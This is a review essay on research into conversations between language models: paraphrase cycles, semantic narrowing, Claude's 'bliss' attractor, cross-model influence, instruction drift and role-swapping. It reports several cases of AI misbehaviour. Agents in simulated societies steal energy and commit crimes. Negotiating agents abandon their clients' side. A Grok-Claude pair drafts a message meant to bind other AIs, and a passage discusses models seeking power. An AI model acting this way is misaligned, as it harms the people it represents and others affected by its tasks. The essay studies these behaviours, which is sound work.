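Perhaps any model that keeps working on its own output will produce less varied text, whatever its character. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with paraphrasing in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had a model reword a sentence, then reword the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models soon alternated between two phrasings, though a sentence can be phrased in many ways. For example, when rewording a sentence about the US Senate filibuster, GPT-4o-mini began with "In this way" and called the filibuster a safeguard in rounds 7 and 9. In round 8, it began with "In this manner" and called the filibuster a protection.

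Wang and colleagues measured the cycle by comparing each version, Tᵢ, with the version two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one version into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle has a τ of 1. On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B.

The cycle continued even when the researchers switched prompts at random or rotated between four different models. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on longer passages from 0.80 to 0.67, which still indicates a strong cycle. When the instructions ruled out the last two versions, the models settled into a cycle of three versions. Each version also became easier to predict from the one before, even for a model that had written neither.

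According to Wang and colleagues, this happens because paraphrasing is reversible, meaning the original sentence is always an acceptable paraphrase of its paraphrase. They found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth. Most conversation isn't reversible, because a question is rarely a good answer to its own answer. But a goodbye is a good reply to a goodbye, and one thank-you can follow another indefinitely, which may be why conversations between assistants so often get stuck on pleasantries.

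Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, looked for narrowing in much longer conversations. In their main experiment, groups of three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or roles. They ran this three times for each of five models, from Microsoft's Phi-4 to Claude Sonnet 5. New words kept appearing, but the meaning changed very little. They measured this change by the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction. On average, the last 500 rounds were only 0.192 away from the first ten. Reddit discussions scored 0.14 higher on this kind of change than model conversations of the same length on the same topics.

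Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen ways of preventing the narrowing, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds. They changed the prompts, removed the models' memory, mixed models from different developers, added more speakers and interrupted the conversation with random material every 30 rounds. None of these methods reliably widened the range of coherent meaning. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2, which makes the choice of each token more random, led Phi-4 to use about 36 times as many different words, but its distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model with rewards for diversity made separate conversations differ from each other, but only because each one degenerated into a different kind of nonsense.

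Two of the tests address the idea that the speakers encourage each other. A single model that continued from its own output levelled off much as a group did, so a partner doesn't seem to be necessary. When the researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3 8B to make it less sycophantic, its bias towards compliance fell by 58%, but the conversations still narrowed. These results count against flattery as the main cause, but not against Alexander's theory in general, because a model that reads its own output is also answering a partner with the same bias.

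Kong and colleagues suspect that conversations converge because models copy earlier text. Components called induction heads find an earlier place where the current text appeared and raise the probability of whatever came next there. In Llama 3 8B, this retrieval became modestly stronger as the conversation went on. The old continuation was the model's top prediction in 61% of 759 cases. Phrases that have already appeared often therefore become more likely to appear again, while rare words drop out.

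"Collapse" is a strong word for what the researchers found. A small distance from the opening shows that a conversation stayed near its starting point, not that it became less varied. The researchers also measured the variety of meaning within a stretch of conversation, on a scale up to 1. It fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts, while the gap between the models and the Reddit users was 0.313, though the researchers divided the text differently for the two comparisons. Most of the sameness therefore seems to be there from the beginning, and the conversation adds a little more.

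It is also uncertain how much of the narrowing is due to post-training. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that stronger, highly aligned models add less and less variety to a group's ideas, even though each idea is better. Kong and colleagues found that two "uncensored" models narrowed as well, but these are chat models with weakened refusals, so they still have most of their post-training. Maiti and colleagues found that base models looped, which is better evidence that repetition can occur without post-training.

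The way models generate text probably explains much of why their conversations narrow, but not which direction they take. That probably depends mostly on each model's training. In experiments by Kong and colleagues, all four models moved from making statements towards asking questions, but they differed in other ways. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna became more collectivist, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 became more individualist. Luna's tone became more detached, and the other three models' tone became warmer.

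### Polite endings without an exit

A chat model can end its own message but usually can't end the conversation. Post-training teaches it to close a helpful conversation with thanks, a kind word about the discussion and an offer of further help. If the other model has learned to do the same, each of these closings prompts a reply.

Bowman's description of Opus 4 is similar. He says two copies can discuss almost any topic until they reach a natural stopping point, and that they then express gratitude for the discussion, which leads into the bliss state. The finished version of OLMo also produced long farewells, in which the copies wished each other calm tides and guiding stars in slightly different words each time.

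If this explanation is right, the strange endings should mostly disappear when the models can leave. That happened with Opus 4, whose copies usually left before reaching bliss. This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because Anthropic changed the supposed cause and the ending changed with it.

But the missing exit explains only the end of the conversation. The copies that could leave still talked about consciousness first, so something else must have brought up that subject. GPT-5.2's copies also weren't trying to say goodbye when they kept revising their career plans. They had a different assistant habit of ending each message by proposing a next step, and nobody was there to turn the offer down. Giving GPT-5.2's copies the same option to leave would help test this account. If it is right, they would use the option much less than Claude's copies did, because they would rarely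 reach a point that looks like an ending.

### Whether the models want to be there

Some people think Claude wants the bliss state, and *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives the argument. In ordinary use, a model can satisfy whatever preferences it has by helping users, avoiding harm and providing accurate information. Without a user, it can't do these things in the usual way, so it moves to the best state still available. If that is right, the conversations may be good for the model, and developers might want to allow them, much as we value people's access to meditation. This could also benefit safety, because a model that wants something so easy to provide has less to gain from seizing power, and people would find it easier to strike deals with.

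The post treats this as less likely than an explanation based on conversational dynamics. It also describes a gloomier possibility, that the bliss state is a malfunction. Two identical copies may lose track of which is which, or turn to mystical language because they can't resolve whether an AI is conscious. The blissful words would then be a sign of confusion or even distress.

One commenter considers it settled that the models converge because of their preferences, since Opus 4 praised the transcripts when Anthropic showed them to it. Someone pointed out in reply that calling a state joyous is different from steering a conversation towards it, and that Claude would probably call plenty of other states joyous. Claude's choices between tasks also suggest different preferences. If the copies of Claude were acting on those, they might write something like a guide to building a cheap water filter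 for disaster areas.

Claude's behavior is better evidence of a preference for the bliss state than what it writes about itself, but the behavior is mixed. In some of Anthropic's audits, Opus 4 drifted into that state even though it had a task to do, as we would expect if it preferred being there. The early exits suggest the opposite. Fish adds that most people don't pursue blissful states either, even though they have heard of them, so leaving early doesn't prove that there was nothing good to stay for.

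The most serious objection is that a conversation can end somewhere neither speaker was trying to go. In the spirituality calculation, each reply is only a little more spiritual than the last, and no reply is meant to bring the level to 0.96. Similarly, two polite people can block a doorway by each insisting that the other go first, although both want to get through.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction within a group of models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the size of the group. If a group can settle on something its members don't favour individually, the outcome of a conversation is a poor guide to what either speaker prefers.

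The argument from preference also leads to implausible conclusions. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.2 prefers to plan imaginary careers, and OLMo at step 6,000 preferred to exchange one paragraph endlessly. Models with different training have different habits, so the conversational explanation implies that their conversations should end up in different places. A GPT model with a taste for maths problems would therefore fit this explanation, though the commenter who favours preference thinks such a model would refute it.

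Even a complete explanation of how models reach the bliss state would not tell us whether they feel anything. Alexander remarks that hippies take up meditation because they are hippies, but they do experience bliss when they reach it, and he can't rule out the same for Claude. Fish reasons that a spiral into anger and distress would have been worrying under some assumptions, so under those assumptions the bliss state is mildly reassuring. He is also unsure whose welfare would be at stake, since a model might be like an actor who greatly enjoys playing a sad scene.

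## What happens when different models are paired

Two copies of a model have the same habits, so each reinforces the other's. When the models are different, one may take on the other's habits, or the pair may behave in a way that neither model does when talking to a copy of itself. To find out which happens, Ko and Geiping compared conversations between different models with conversations between copies of the same models.

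### Measuring who moves

In each debate, one model had to support a proposal and the other had to oppose it. The system prompt told both models that they were on an online forum and that they "intrinsically" believed their assigned viewpoints, for instance that free tuition would reduce student debt. Each debate opened with a neutral remark and lasted 20 turns. The topics ranged from the death penalty to Pokémon GO.

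Ko and Geiping compared the messages by their 384-number embeddings. They subtracted the average embedding of all messages on the same topic to remove the topic's effect. They treated the last message as the conversation's endpoint.

In self-conversations, each model's endpoints appeared to form a region of their own. The score behind this finding compares model A with the nearest other model, B:

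S = D(A, B) / W(A)

W(A), the spread of A, is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and their centre. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B, and it always equals W(A) plus W(B) plus the squared distance between the two centres. The score therefore can't fall below 1, although Ko and Geiping read a score above 1 as a sign of separation. Two regions with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and half of the eight models scored less than that.

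There is better evidence that the regions exist. The researchers repeated some self-conversations with three random seeds, and these ended in similar places each time. In a two-dimensional version of the data, the endpoints also grouped by model more than chance would explain, though only weakly (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). The regions are probably real, but they are broad and overlap a good deal.

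The measures of influence compare where a model ends up with and without its partner. For one topic, let a and b be the endpoints of A and B when each talks to itself, and let a′ and b′ be their endpoints when they talk to each other. Pair contraction shows how much closer together the two models finish:

C = 1 − |a′ − b′| / |a − b|

The bars stand for distance. C is 1 if the models finish at the same point, 0 if they finish as far apart as they would alone, and negative if they finish further apart.

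The pull towards the partner shows how far A travels along the line from its own usual endpoint to B's:

P(A) = (a′ − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates of the two movements and adding the products. A pull of 0 means that A made no progress towards B, and a pull of 1 means that A went the whole way. The dominance of A over B is P(B) − P(A), which is positive when B moves further towards A than A moves towards B.

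This example uses invented numbers and two dimensions. Alone, A ends at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0). Together, A ends at (2, 4) and B at (5, 0). A has moved 2 of the 10 units towards B, so its pull is 0.2. B has moved 5 units towards A, so its pull is 0.5. A's dominance is the difference, 0.3. The distance between the models has fallen from 10 to 5, so the contraction is 0.5. It would have been 0.7 if A had not also moved 4 units sideways.

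Some of the pull may be due to chance. Suppose one of A's self-conversations happened to end with an odd habit that neither model usually has. A second conversation would probably lack that habit, so its endpoint would be a little closer to B's even if B had no influence. Measuring the pull between repeated self-conversations would show how large this effect is.

### Claude Haiku and its partners

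The distance between paired models shrank by an average of 23.6% across 17 pairings, so the models usually moved closer together but kept most of their differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most influence. It had the lowest average pull towards its partners of the seven models, at 0.27, and most partners moved further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards them.

| Partner | Haiku's dominance | Contraction |
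|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.54 | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 32.2% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.48 | 36.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.26 | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.04 | 26.9% |

The result for Qwen is too small to distinguish from zero. Nemotron moved far toward Haiku, but the two ended hardly any closer because of sideways movement. Across all pairs, sideways movement averaged 0.82 of the distance between the two models' usual endpoints. Swapping in a model's self-conversation on a different topic gives 0.75, so the sideways movement doesn't mean that the pairing created something new.

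GPT-4.1 nano appears to be the most easily influenced model, with a pull of 0.67. But it was paired only with GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model, so we can't tell whether Claude or Grok would influence it as much.

Which model dominates can also depend on the calculation. Ko and Geiping compared endpoints topic by topic and then averaged the results, which is the more sensible order. When they averaged the endpoints first, the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairings. However, they list Qwen and Grok in both orders, and Qwen dominates by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.26.

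A model judge then scored the messages for traits such as flattery and agreement. When Haiku talked to a copy of itself, about a third of its argument was commentary on the conversation. Other models' share of such commentary was 15 percentage points higher when they talked to Haiku than when they talked to copies of themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and was soon analysing the conversation too. Haiku's partners also adopted its use of bold type and its talk of ending the conversation.

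Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini made their partners more flattering, and Nemotron made its partners more forceful. Grok lowered its partners' agreement by 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, more than any other model did. By the embedding measure, however, Grok mostly followed its partners, so a model can evidently lead its partner in one respect and follow it in another.

Embeddings capture the general subject and style of a message well, but they can miss its most important content. In Grok's debates, messages from opposite sides came to have similar embeddings even though their stances remained different. A single dangerous sentence in a long, friendly message might also barely change its embedding. Ko and Geiping found much the same pattern with a second embedding model, so the results are not specific to the first, but the second probably misses similar things.

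The endpoints may also not be stable. The conversations were still drifting away from their opening topics at turn 20, and some of the strangest self-conversations took longer than that to develop. A debate also gives the models a question to answer and a reason to disagree. Even so, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, so the instruction to take sides had much less effect by then.

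### Grok, Claude and an invented colour

The small team that compared self-conversations in February 2026 also let Grok talk to a Claude Sonnet model. Sonnet offered Grok a vow and asked it to describe a colour it had never seen, one with "the frequency of mutual recognition". Grok named the colour "synchroil". Within several turns, the two wrote a five-clause covenant to honour the colour, performed a "rite of encoding", and drafted a message meant to bind any other AI that read it.

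Sonnet then wrote that the two models were repeating their own outputs and that it might be better to stop. Grok agreed, but in the same ceremonial language, and the conversation shrank to wave emoji and a line saying that synchroil was at rest. Describing the loop was not enough to get the models out of it, as with the copies of Claude Mythos Preview that wrote at length about being unable to stop.

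The researcher had expected Grok to drive Claude insane. But in the published excerpts, Sonnet proposed the vow and the colour, so it contributed at least as much as Grok to the escalation. The result differs from both the word salad of Grok's self-conversations and the bliss state. This is only one conversation, though, and other pairings might behave differently. Nobody tested whether the message to other AIs affected them.

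### Groups with assigned opinions

Researchers were already studying groups of models in 2024, mostly to see if they could replace human participants in social experiments. The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. However, the experiments separate a persona's public statements from its private answers, which most later work on free conversation does not do.

In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave copies of GPT-3.5 different nationalities and put them in groups of five. Each agent first privately answered a question about international relations, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. The researchers removed agents whose answers did not fit survey data from their country. The rest discussed the question, then answered it privately again.

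In debates, agents who were alone in their opinion changed their private answer 46% of the time, usually to the group's answer. Some of this is probably noise, because 15% of agents in unanimous groups also changed. In classic experiments on people, having even one ally makes a dissenter much less likely to conform. In these debates an ally made little difference, and 44% of dissenters who had one still changed their answer. The agent who spoke first sometimes changed its position after learning only which nationalities were in the group.

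Baltaji and colleagues suggest that a model does not clearly separate its own role from the other text in its prompt, so any opinion in the discussion has some influence on it. When agents were told to collaborate, a few spoke as a different nationality, in about one of every 200 messages. When told to debate, agents did this less often, invented fewer new opinions, and were slightly less likely to give up opinions that no other agent held. These results conflict with the claim in the paper's abstract that debate instructions make personas less constant.

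*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) also found conformity in groups of models, this time on reasoning problems. How much they conformed depended on the model, the length of the interaction and the size of the majority. More detailed personas seemed to reduce conformity.

Agents may change their minds for a simpler reason, which is that they drift back towards what the model would have answered anyway. For *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) wrote background stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democrat agents and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They measured the model's default opinion with another agent, told only "You are an American". After each round, every agent privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10.

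The default agent's views hardly changed, while the partisans drifted towards them. On every topic except immigration, the default agent was close to the Democrats, so the Republicans moved the most. The partisans drifted the same way when the default agent took no part. Even two Republicans talking to each other became more moderate, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme. This resembles the drift towards a resting level when models debated public policy with copies of themselves.

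Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed Mistral 7B's default views by training it on 2,000 answers it had written as a Republican, and repeated the debates with the original background stories. The Republican and Democrat agents both moved towards the new default. Since the personas were unchanged, this is strong evidence that the underlying model's default views influenced the agents. The main uncertainty is whether an agent's rating from 0 to 10 reflects how it argues.

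Newer persona agents are still unreliable. *PICon* (2026) compares eight of them with 63 people on a series of linked questions. It checks whether the answers agree with each other and with the facts, and whether they stay the same when a question is repeated. None of the agents did well on all three.

### Moltbook and its human authors

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, seemed to offer a much bigger experiment. Within days, its agents were debating their own consciousness, announcing the end of humanity and promoting a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, but people wrote the agents' personality files and could tell them what to post. A security flaw also let outsiders post as any agent, and the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts.

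In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. Agents on Moltbook typically wake on a fixed schedule, every four hours or more, so unprompted posts should be evenly spaced. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. The result is 0 for an account that posts exactly every four hours and above 1 for a very irregular one.

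Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. None of the six famous themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. The posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency first came from irregular accounts. Talk of "my human" echoed the site's instructions to agents.

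These percentages are less certain than they look, because an agent can post irregularly if its computer was off, and a person can schedule posts at regular times. Neither the content of the posts nor the details of the accounts' owners matched the classification by timing, so Li relies on evidence from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But Li writes in one passage that the human-influenced accounts returned first, and in another that the autonomous ones did. I think the study shows that many of the famous posts may have been human work, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many.

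Moltbook's agents may not have needed human involvement to start talking about consciousness. When the February 2026 team simulated a forum thread using Moltbook's prompts, its Claude agents reached the subject after about 20 turns. But real Moltbook threads rarely lasted that long. About 94% of comments were direct replies to a post, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time. Four accounts, probably part of a coordinated bot farm, wrote roughly a third of the comments in the early data.

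The forum is therefore little help in understanding long conversations between models, though it may be more useful for studying how an audience affects them. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports, citing other research, that agents there drifted from their assigned roles towards the kind of content that received upvotes.

### Simulated societies

The startup Emergence AI ran five simulated societies in 2026 in its Emergence World, according to the news outlet SAN. Each society had ten agents, who had to solve problems to earn energy. Four of the societies used a single model each (Claude, Grok, Gemini or GPT-5 Mini), and the fifth mixed the models.

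All ten Claude agents survived the full 16 days without a recorded crime. They voted on 58 proposals and agreed 98% of the time. The GPT-5 Mini agents were peaceful too, but never worked out how to earn energy and died within a week. Grok's society collapsed after four days and 183 crimes. Gemini's recorded 683 crimes in 15 days, about 46 a day, which was almost the same rate as Grok's.

In the mixed society, the Claude agents started stealing energy after other agents did. Emergence AI calls this "normative drift" and concludes that an AI's safety depends on its surroundings. If that is right, it is more worrying than borrowed bold type or an invented colour, because other models changed what the Claude agents did as well as how they talked.

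However, this was a company demonstration with only one run per society. The Claude agents may have stolen because other agents had robbed them and left them short of energy, in which case they might also have stolen in an all-Claude society with less energy available. To distinguish imitation from need, Emergence AI would have to run the mixed society many times, varying how much energy the Claude agents had and whether their neighbours stole.

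## How an assigned role is lost during a conversation

A system prompt often gives a chat model a narrower role than helpful assistant. It may tell the model to reply only in French, to book a hotel room for a customer, or to be a companion called Paul. The model can lose this role during an ordinary conversation, even if nobody is trying to make it do so.

A model can lose its assigned role in at least three ways. It can gradually stop following its instructions, so that a chatbot told to reply in French is answering in English a few exchanges later. It can swap roles with its partner, as when an agent that should be booking a room starts offering a package to the hotel's own agent. Or it can fall back to the assistant character, so that a model playing Paul responds to a greeting as if Paul were someone else. These failures can look alike, but they seem to have different causes, and a remedy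 for one may not help with another.

### Instructions that fade

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues connected two copies of Llama 2 70B, a chat model from Meta, and gave each its own system prompt. One copy played the user and the other was the agent under test. In the paper's example, the user's prompt is "You are very happy! Always respond with lots of joy" and the agent's is "Always reply in French." The user opened with a stock question, such as what the agent thought of celebrity culture. The two then talked for eight rounds, each sending one message per round.

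To test the agent at a given round, the researchers replaced the user's message from that round with a test question and had the agent answer again. The test question didn't stay in the conversation, so it couldn't affect later rounds. The French-speaking agent, for instance, had to say what it does in London as a tourist, and a language-detection program scored from 0 to 1 how likely the answer was to be in French. Some questions were meant to draw the agent out of its role, such as asking an agent told to be joyful to describe its most disappointing experience.

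The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, each with code to score how well an agent followed it, and ran 200 conversations between agents with randomly paired prompts. Over eight rounds, the agents' average score for following their own prompts fell steadily, while they increasingly followed their partners' prompts, which they could infer only from the partners' messages. An agent told to speak French, paired with one told to be very happy, would therefore tend to speak less French and sound more joyful.

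The paper was first titled *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, but the later version uses the term "instruction drift". The new term fits better because only one of the five categories of prompt concerned the agent's character. The others covered its language, the format of its answers, multiple-choice replies and facts to remember. A model could stop answering in French and still be recognisably the same character.

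### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suspected that the agents were paying less and less attention to their prompts. "Attention" has a technical meaning here. When a language model predicts the next token, components called attention heads decide how much to draw on each earlier token. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

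π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

Here t is the number of tokens in the conversation so far, s is the number in the system prompt, and α₁ to αₛ are the weights on those s tokens.

If every token had the same weight, the system prompt's share of the attention, π(t), would be s/t, where s is the number of tokens in the system prompt and t is the number in the whole context. A system prompt of 100 tokens would get 50% of the attention in a context of 200 tokens, but only 2.5% in a context of 4,000, which is close to Llama 2's limit.

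Real attention is far from equal. A head compares a list of numbers for the current token, its query q, with a list for each earlier token, its key k, and the weight grows exponentially with how well they match:

αⱼ is proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. Suppose that the system prompt's tokens each score 3 points higher than the rest. (The number is invented.) Each then gets about 20 times as much weight as an ordinary token, and the 100-token prompt keeps about 34% of the attention even in a context of 4,000 tokens. So a long conversation doesn't have to drown out a system prompt, as long as the model keeps treating the prompt as relevant.

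The measurements don't match equal attention either. Li and colleagues tracked π(t) in 12 conversations with a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. The prompt's share hardly changed while the agent was writing a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. With equal attention, it would also have fallen during replies, for example from 50% to 33% over a 100-token reply. Length alone doesn't explain the decline, and the arrival of the partner's text seems to matter more. However, the published curves come from only one of the model's many attention heads.

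Li and colleagues also propose a mathematical explanation for these steps. The model represents each token as a vector in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the vectors for the system prompt's tokens tend to point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. In a simplified version of the model, everything the model writes stays in or near that cone. Text from outside can point in any direction, so it widens the cone, and the prompt accounts for a smaller share of it.

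The proof about outside text assumes random tokens, and it guarantees that they will fill the whole space only once there are more than four times as many tokens as dimensions. For Llama 2 70B, this means more than 32,768 tokens, about eight times the model's context limit. The argument gives a plausible reason for the direction of the effect, but it can't be used to predict how quickly a real agent will forget its instructions.

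The researchers accept that they have only shown attention and obedience declining together. Their remedy, split-softmax, partly tests whether one causes the other. It replaces the system prompt's share of attention, π(t), with π(t)ᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the weights on all other tokens so that the total remains 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 2.5% becomes 15.8%, and a smaller k raises it further.

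Agents with this boost followed their instructions better. This fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because giving any instruction more weight would probably make a model follow it more closely, whatever had made its influence fade.

With split-softmax, the more closely the agents followed their system prompts, the worse they did on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same was true of two other remedies, so Li and colleagues compared all three at an equal loss of exam performance. One of the other two was to repeat the system prompt before the user's messages. The second, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the results. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly after that. Repetition was the best method late in the conversation and split-softmax the best early on. The comparison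 used only five system prompts, so small differences between the methods don't mean much.

Repetition is the easiest of these methods to use because it doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it takes up space in the context. Split-softmax and activation capping both require that access. Activation capping is a more recent method that limits how far a model's internal activity can move from the assistant character.

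### Fading in newer models

Llama 2 is now very old, and eight rounds should not be taken as a rule for current models, but the problem persists. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a finding by Robinette and colleagues from the same year that several kinds of model follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Yan and colleagues had earlier found that models gradually forget the limits a user has set and return to their default way of replying. Choi, Hong and colleagues had also studied the problem by 2024 in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, which later work cites as showing that personas can drift under conversational pressure.

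*Prompting Against Persona Drift* also gives reasons why larger context windows might not be enough. One is that a model can't concentrate harder when distractions build up, as a person can. Another is that models learn to flatter, because developers reward them for replies that people find agreeable. The agreeable reply to the latest message may not be the one the system prompt calls for.

Results for the strongest recent models are mixed. The copies of GPT-5.2 that had nine prohibitions in their system prompt were building procedures again by turn 22. In an experiment described below, Claude Opus 4.5 kept its persona in all 46 tests in which the persona stayed in the system prompt. The two results aren't really comparable, because keeping the name Paul is probably much easier than following nine prohibitions that go against a model's usual behavior.

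### Agents that swap sides

An agent that starts to follow its partner's instructions may take on the partner's role. Guohao Li and colleagues encountered this problem in 2023 with CAMEL, a framework in which two models hold a structured conversation in assigned roles. Ko and Geiping mention role-flipping among the failures CAMEL documented.

The message labels probably contribute to this. A model playing a hotel guest still writes under the assistant label, where it learned to help customers. The hotel's role is easier to play because serving customers is close to what an assistant already does.

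In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) studied role-swapping on a larger scale. They had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent had private instructions, its own tools and a private score to maximise, and the two could exchange only messages. The researchers call it "echoing" when an agent abandons its own role and takes on its partner's.

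In one example, a customer agent is supposed to negotiate a room for a human client, but it starts talking as if it were the hotel and proposes a package. The hotel's agent accepts the package without pointing out the mix-up, though a human clerk would probably have asked what was going on.

The researchers combined 22 customer agents with three seller agents, which makes 66 configurations, and ran over 2,500 conversations. (Some of the 22 were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.) GPT-4o then read each finished conversation and judged whether an agent had switched roles, which agent it was and where the switch began. The rates differed enormously between models:

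| Model playing the customer | Echoing rate in sales conversations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the type of sale |
| GPT-4o | 17–58%, depending on the type of sale |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the type of sale |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the type of sale |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to rank because their rates varied by about 43 percentage points between types of sale. GPT-4o did worst with cars and best with industrial supplies. Model size doesn't explain much of this, since both Llama models did better than several larger ones. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute the differences to training data and post-training, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by changing either.

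The lowest echoing rates may partly reflect errors by the judge, GPT-4o. People who checked 150 of the conversations agreed with its verdict 91.1% of the time. An error rate of about one in eleven could account for a good part of a 5% echoing rate, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash's 70%.

Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this is because the models saw more examples of business roles in training, and the assistant label may contribute too. Models that simulate users in tests also tend to start acting as helpers, probably for similar reasons.

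When one agent played a doctor and the other a patient, however, most models did not echo at all. GPT-5 echoed in 2% of conversations, the Gemini 2.5 models in 15–18% and Llama 3.1 8B in 30%. The researchers think a doctor's authority makes the two roles easier to keep apart, but this would not explain why Llama 8B echoed so much more often than it had in sales conversations. They also warn that doctors and patients legitimately share information, which makes it harder to tell when one has taken over the other's role.

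### Reasoning, reminders and a label on every reply

Reasoning lowered the echoing rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.7% at low effort, and more effort didn't lower it further (32.8% at medium and 32.9% at high). We might expect reasoning to help more if agents simply lost track of who they were. But the model also predicts its reasoning from the same conversation, so a model that has already started to sound like the hotel may well reason like one.

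Clearer prompts did not solve the problem either. The shortest prompt told the agent only that it was a customer booking a room. The longest added that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate stayed between 64% and 73% with every prompt, and the OpenAI models' results were mixed.

Echoing usually began late, at turn 7.6 on average, and became more likely as the conversation went on. This is consistent with instructions losing their influence as the context grows. The researchers tried reminding the agents of their roles every few turns, but this made the conversations disordered. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 rarely echoed, but when they did, they typically began around the third or fourth turn, too early for a long context to be the whole explanation.

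A small change to the format worked much better. The agents had to begin each reply with a short description of their role, and the software passed on only the message that followed. This reduced echoing to about 9%, probably because the model now predicts each message right after describing its own role.

Comparing the result with the headline figure of 70% overstates the drop. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this format only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models could not reliably combine it with tools. The test therefore left out the model with by far the highest echoing rate, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 already had low rates without the format.

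Role-swapping is easy to overlook because the agents still complete their tasks. About 93% of conversations ended in a deal or another normal conclusion. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude from this that measures of task completion hide the failure, and the hotel example supports them. However, they looked for echoing only in the completed conversations. If an agent's confusion caused some of the other 7% to fail, their figures wouldn't show it.

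They also believe the problem is specific to agents talking to other agents, because a human would correct the confused agent. This seems reasonable, but the experiments paired agents only with agents. Testing it would require running the same negotiations with a person on one side and counting how often the agent loses its role and how often the person notices.

### Falling back to the assistant

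In February 2026, a user said hello on the messaging app Discord to Paul, a personal agent that ran around the clock on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent referred to Paul as someone else and said it didn't have direct access to Discord. "I'm reading you on Discord, mate," the user wrote, and the agent went back to chatting as Paul.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated what had gone wrong but could not reproduce the failure in 46 attempts, even by replaying the original conversation word for word. This counted against the first theory, that a long run of "heartbeats" had weakened Paul's persona, much as a long conversation weakens an instruction. Heartbeats are automatic messages that tell an agent to check whether there is anything to do, and Paul received them between human messages.

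The actual cause was in the software that ran the agent, which put the persona in the system prompt when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478. The full earlier conversation was still there, including everything the model had written as Paul, but the system prompt no longer assigned it that role. It contained only the surrounding software's standard prompt, which identifies the model as Claude.

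This accident made a good experiment possible because it separates information about a persona from the instruction to be that persona. Fraile Navarro ran sessions with and without the persona in the system prompt, and varied what happened before a human greeted the agent. An agent failed if it referred to Paul as someone else, did not recognise the messaging channel, or added the heartbeat's standard reply code to its answer to the human.

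| Persona in the system prompt | Before the human's greeting | Sessions with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 |
| On the first turn only | 1 heartbeat | 10 of 10 |
| On the first turn only | 3 heartbeats | 10 of 10 |
| On the first turn only | 7 heartbeats | 7 of 10 |
| On the first turn only | 15 heartbeats | 10 of 10 |

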